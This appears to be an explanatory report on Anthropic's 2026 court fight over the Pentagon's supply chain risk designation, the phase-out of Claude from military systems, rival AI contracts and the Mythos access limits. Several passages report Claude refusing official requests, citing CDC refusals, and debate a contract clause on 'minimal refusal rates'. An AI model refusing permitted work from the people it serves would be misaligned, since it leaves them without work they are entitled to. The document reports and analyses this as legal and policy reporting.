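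- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operations.
- It used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

The approval role amounted to the offer of exceptions that the two sides had disputed since December. The last item came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The remaining items were the first, a contract position, and the third, public criticism. The two courts later disagreed about which of these had motivated the government.

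### Lin's rulings in California

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before 27 February, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Her 59-page judgment of 27 August made the result permanent.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of a "master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed the company's behavior in the press among his reasons. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had recorded no supply chain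 concern until the argument became public.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign of pretext, since an official would be unlikely to pursue a contract with a suspected saboteur. But the email also gives the government some support. If a signature would have settled the dispute, the Pentagon wanted the contract term, and Anthropic's criticism seems less important. Lin answered that the government was running two tracks. The private talks stayed polite and hopeful, while the punishment followed the publicity and came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal once it had made an example of Anthropic.

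Lin's due process ruling rested largely on precedents from the D.C. Circuit. Nine days earlier, that court had held that the Pentagon could not label the Chinese company Hesai a "Chinese military company" without first disclosing its unclassified evidence and giving Hesai a chance to answer. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued.

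Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier who openly "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the files nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discuss any. For these reasons, and because the official rationale kept changing, she found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision made without genuine reasoning. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It conceded that no statute authorized the ban and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

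Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had cited a few procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. A separate claim that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority succeeded against the Pentagon and eight others, but failed against five that had taken only interim steps, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Lin also entered judgment for four bodies that had done nothing to carry out the order, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors.

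Gellis and Masnick note in *supply chain risk* (2026) that Anthropic received both remedies it had sought: a permanent injunction and vacatur, which cancels the designation. Lin refused even a seven-day pause, noting that the government had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it. That uncertainty gives the Pentagon some reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but less reason to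 ban commercial dealings unrelated to the military.

### The ruling in Washington

On 8 April, by contrast, D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

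At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks are true of large language models in general, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's 25 September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Stanciuc summarizes its reasoning in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further integration of Claude into its information systems was a risk the law covers. Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from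 doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. Katsas concluded that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

The majority relied on a different account of the facts from Lin's. She had treated the limits on Pentagon work as purely contractual. The refusals that the government stressed most in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and involved the commercial model. They show that Claude can refuse an official request, but they are weak evidence about the version the military had.

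On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supports more AI regulation. The panel had leaned this way since April, when it called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But Lin had identified different speech as the target, namely Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. The majority's finding addresses only part of Lin's case, because the Pentagon could have been indifferent to Amodei's views on regulation and still have punished him for airing the contract dispute.

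The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, but that chance came late. Anthropic said in its opening brief that it had received the formal determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. According to the docket, the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration reached the company around 4 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition, apparently against that decision, and the court joined it to the first. Hearing a supplier after excluding it is defensible if the danger is urgent, and the panel had stressed in April that the country was at war. But the urgency is harder to see when the Pentagon had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

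Accounts of Henderson's dissent conflict. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes from the dissent, in which she denied that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is the kind of risk the law covers. If the summary were correct, she would also have agreed with the majority on the main statutory question.

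### Does a supply chain risk need a hostile motive?

Suppose a company sells the Army survey drones with software that keeps them from flying near airports, and the manual discloses this. The limit could ruin a mission at an enemy airfield. On Henderson's view, and on Lin's reading of the older law, the Army can refuse the drones or negotiate over the software, but it cannot label the company a supply chain risk. If the company had hidden the limit to hamper the Army, it would qualify as a supply chain risk under any of the judges' readings. The majority's reasoning might also apply to the disclosed limit if the Army had good grounds to expect disruption.

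A practical argument for the majority's approach is that a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the vendor's motive, and a commander cannot rely on good intentions when planning. The wording of Section 4713 also supports the approach. It covers "any person" and attaches "maliciously" to only one item on its list, which suggests that the others don't all require malice.

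Henderson's side can answer that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, which describe sabotage and similar wrongs. Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. A contract clause also doesn't manipulate software, since it leaves the product exactly as the buyer tested it. The majority's reading therefore depends on Claude's built-in restrictions, which makes the majority's account of the facts especially important.

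The purpose of these laws also favors Henderson. A buyer who knows about a product's limit can decline to buy it, and needs special powers mainly against dangers it cannot see. In California, the government replied that declining to buy from Anthropic would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. This is a real problem, since the Pentagon got Claude mostly through partners. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include the ordinary version of Claude.

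The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is not neutral, since it had backed Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government. Its worry is still reasonable, because nearly all commercial software comes with limits on use, and under the majority's approach vendors have no clear way to tell which limits might lead to an exclusion.

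The rulings' interpretations of the two statutes are compatible, because Section 3252 requires an "adversary" and Section 4713 does not. The government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex reports in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, because they concern the same officials making the same decision on the same day.

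### What remains in force

Anthropic's victory in California and its defeat in Washington leave this position:

| Who | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | The Section 4713 designation still excludes Claude; the Section 3252 designation is void |
| Defense contractors, in Pentagon work | Still barred from using Claude |
| Defense contractors, in other work | Free to deal with Anthropic |
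| Other federal agencies | Free to use Claude, and free to choose another supplier |

Some writers, including Stanciuc, say the label bars the military's contractors from using Claude, without limiting this to their military work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) more narrowly and accurately describes the restriction as covering contractors' use of Claude "for Pentagon work". A broader ban would amount to the one Hegseth posted on 27 February, which the government no longer defends.

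It is less clear whether the Pentagon canceled the July 2025 agreement. According to the Clearinghouse, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, with its full bench instead of a three-judge panel. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Those reversals show that the court is willing to step in, but they are little evidence of how often it turns such requests down. The designation stays in force in the meantime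 because no court has suspended it.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment was still in effect on 25 September, according to ABC News. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a final judgment, and it is unclear whether it appealed. A win for Anthropic before the full D.C. Circuit could remove the last formal bar on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy it.

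## Military use of Claude after the ban and the agreements with its rivals

On 17 March 2026, two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, the military was still using Claude in the war in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products "currently being used in US military operations in Iran". Stanley was in a position to know because he heads CDAO, the office that made the 2025 awards. His remark is the best public evidence of Claude's wartime use, but it doesn't show how the military was using it.

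### Venezuela, Iran and Maven

Anthropic describes the military's uses of Claude only by category: intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations "and more". Reports about particular operations are more specific but less well supported.

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) says that the military used Anthropic's models in "both the Venezuela and Iran operations". The article is about the company's investors and makes this claim in passing, without giving a source. The court cases lend it some support. Michael complained in his memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude during active operations, and the D.C. Circuit majority mentioned a contract dispute over an operation overseas. The timing fits the Venezuela operation, in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Claude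 probably had some part in that operation, but its role could have been anything from summarizing documents to helping plan the raid.

The Intercept cites a March *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in the Iran bombing campaign, including for "target identification". The Intercept's summary doesn't name the Journal's sources. Stanley's remark supports the claim that the military used Claude in the campaign, but not that it used Claude to identify targets. "Target identification" could mean that Claude searched intelligence reports for the location of a headquarters, or that it produced a ranked list of sites to strike. Neither use would breach Anthropic's weapons restriction if people chose and approved the targets.

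The Pentagon's use of Claude in March was within the government's own rules, though The Intercept's phrase "despite Hegseth's ban" makes it sound like defiance. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth wrote in the post announcing his ban that Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Still, relying on the company's models in a war seems at odds with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage operations.

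Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. His answer is believable because Anthropic cannot read prompts on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its contractors would have any records that could settle the matter.

The evidence is better for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that the military uses to combine and analyze intelligence. In September, Michael confirmed on the record that Maven had depended on Anthropic's models, telling reporters that all of its work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Claude had been the only frontier model in the department's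 classified workflows, and it got there through Palantir. That makes Maven the most likely route by which Claude reached the officers planning strikes on Iran, though this is an inference.

### The phase-out

On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. It missed that deadline by about a month.

| Date in 2026 | Stage of the removal | Who reported it |
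|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Replacement more than a month from starting | Stanley |
| 15 June | At least two-thirds of AI workflows moved | The Pentagon, on X |
| 10 September | About 90 percent of classified work moved, including all of Maven | Michael |
| 5 October | Use of Anthropic's products over | The BBC |

These figures don't form a single series because the June statement, which Fortune (2026) quotes, counted "AI workflows", while Michael was talking about classified systems. Neither defined the unit. All the progress figures come from the department.

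정 (2026) relayed the BBC's report to Korean readers in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, writing that the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into so many systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but the dates in the article are only five weeks apart. On 10 September, Michael had said he expected to finish by the end of that month, which fits the October date.

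The Air Force Research Laboratory also told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a memo obtained by the trade publication Breaking Defense and cited in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). That is only one day before the Pentagon's deadline, although TechNews presents it as a dramatic acceleration. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the designation letter as applying only where customers use Claude "as a direct part of" their Pentagon contracts.

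Judge Lin's August ruling did not interrupt any of this, because it left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

Michael said that the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was not a neutral judge, because he had led the failed negotiation and backed the replacements. Another official told Vincent anonymously that they pay for Claude at home and finish in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which doesn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best.

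Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it. That is a good reason to add suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon had to drop Anthropic.

### What became of the $200 million agreement

Nobody has published a termination notice for Anthropic's July 2025 agreement. The Clearinghouse says that the department canceled its contracts with the company, but gives no date, contract number or sum. The government's lawyers, who are a better source, told the California court that the department had not yet done so. The Pentagon may have canceled the agreement after that.

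The Pentagon may also have left the agreement, which probably runs until July 2027, in place and stopped assigning work under it. The Section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the department whether or not the agreement is still in force.

The amount the Pentagon paid Anthropic is also unknown. The public record shows only the roughly $2 million that CDAO obligated at the start, and Anthropic almost certainly received nothing close to $200 million. The Intercept reports that the parties fell out while negotiating amendments to the 2025 deals, and amendments were the obvious way for the company to receive larger sums.

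The dispute could cost Anthropic far more than it lost on the agreement. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, made public on 26 October, the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It told investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Companies have a legal incentive to emphasize possible harms in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast.

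### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Under the amendment, OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in each region, such as Central Command. OpenAI could therefore have staff in the kind of headquarters where Claude was reportedly helping to identify targets, which might give it a view of actual use that Anthropic never had. But the engineers are there to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules may limit what they can tell their employer.

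On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements to put frontier AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven, probably because they leave out Oracle, which is listed last. xAI is included under SpaceX, its parent company.

Michael told CNBC that the eight companies included makers of proprietary models, providers of open-source ones, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The inclusion of open-source providers was new. It also suits a department that has just had a dispute with a supplier, because a customer that holds an open model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer later decides. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for the most sensitive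 material. DefenseScoop could not establish how many of the companies already had authorization to operate at those levels, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

The phrase "lawful operational use" is nearly all the public has seen of Google's and xAI's agreements. It matches Hegseth's January instruction that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The Intercept found no oversight section in either company's released papers, but those papers don't include the classified-network agreements, where such a section would most likely appear. It is unknown whether either company won any limits of its own.

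Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the announcement "smartly highlights upfront" the promise of lawful use and so addresses some of the public's anxiety. That promise addresses only the worry that the military would break the law, while Anthropic's complaint was about what the law permits. Kahn also said that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and that comparing several models would help them learn where each one fails.

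### OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI says it obtained the protections Anthropic was punished for demanding. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects three restrictions, which bar the military from using OpenAI's models to surveil Americans en masse, direct autonomous weapons or automate high-stakes decisions. On paper, that is one more restriction than Anthropic asked for, but The Intercept concludes that the deal's wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

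These accounts conflict only if the contract defines the restrictions independently of the law. An outright ban on mass domestic surveillance would forbid profiling millions of Americans from legally bought location records, while a ban only on surveillance that violates existing law would permit it. The narrower ban would not prevent the lawful surveillance that worried Amodei, but it still has some value, because illegal surveillance would also breach the contract, and OpenAI could then object or withdraw.

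A ban on directing autonomous weapons adds a restriction to an "all lawful uses" clause only if it applies where the law and Pentagon policy would allow a weapon to act without human control. Even a firm ban on "directing" such a weapon might allow a model to help choose its targets beforehand.

Evans's word "reflected" could describe a clause that sets limits beyond the law or a weaker one that does not. The weaker kind seems more likely, since it would be odd for the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic for insisting on such limits and grant them to OpenAI on the same day. The blacked-out section on "System Oversight" could change this conclusion, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI can say how.

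Evans also described OpenAI's tools as "refusing uses that cross the red lines", which suggests that the model has built-in safeguards in addition to those in the contract. If the military's version has them, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI the kind of built-in restriction that the D.C. Circuit majority counted against Anthropic.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A separate dispute concerns how often OpenAI's military models may refuse a request. The Pentagon released papers to The Intercept that included an updated contract labeled "P00003". Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined there as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate page agreeing to a version of P00003.

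OpenAI denies that it agreed to this version. Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, OpenAI rejected the language, and the department agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

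Bliss's denial is narrower than it looks. It would be true even if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. Evans's denial leaves no such gap, and it is plausible, because drafts of an amendment often carry the same number as the final text and the signature page doesn't reproduce the clause. But the Justice Department's lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, and neither side has produced the text it says is correct. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official who promised The Intercept a full explanation, then stopped replying. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. (The Intercept has its own quarrel with OpenAI, which it is suing over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.)

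Even on OpenAI's account, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That may be right, but the phrase could also describe a model like Claude Gov, which refused less than the civilian model while Anthropic kept its two contractual restrictions. A model that rarely refuses is a greater concern when the contract allows every lawful use, because then neither the software nor the terms would stop a lawful but troubling request.

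### Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying to get Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 10 June 2026, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain the model or use it on their networks.

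The White House then restricted Mythos. Over the weekend of 13 June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, according to Fortune. That same weekend, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". Ten days later, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, the current version, because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

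The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department, which Hegseth runs. It was using Anthropic's cybersecurity model almost four months after he designated the company a danger to national security systems, and part of the agency lost access only after a White House measure required it.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that US authorities, having blocked Mythos 5 over national security concerns, agreed to limited access by 27 June. That article and Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) both report that Anthropic began restoring the model to selected organizations. The block was separate from the supply chain dispute, because an export control restricts who may have a powerful technology, whereas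 the supply chain designation treats the supplier as a risk to the government that buys from it. An administration can hold both views, but it is hard to explain to an agency that it needs a model from a company it is supposed to avoid.

The administration was still divided in September. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reported on September 3 that the Pentagon was standing by the exclusion after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cast doubt on it. A month later, 정 reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Taken literally, that would include any access to Mythos that the NSA still had, but the article mentions neither the agency nor the model.
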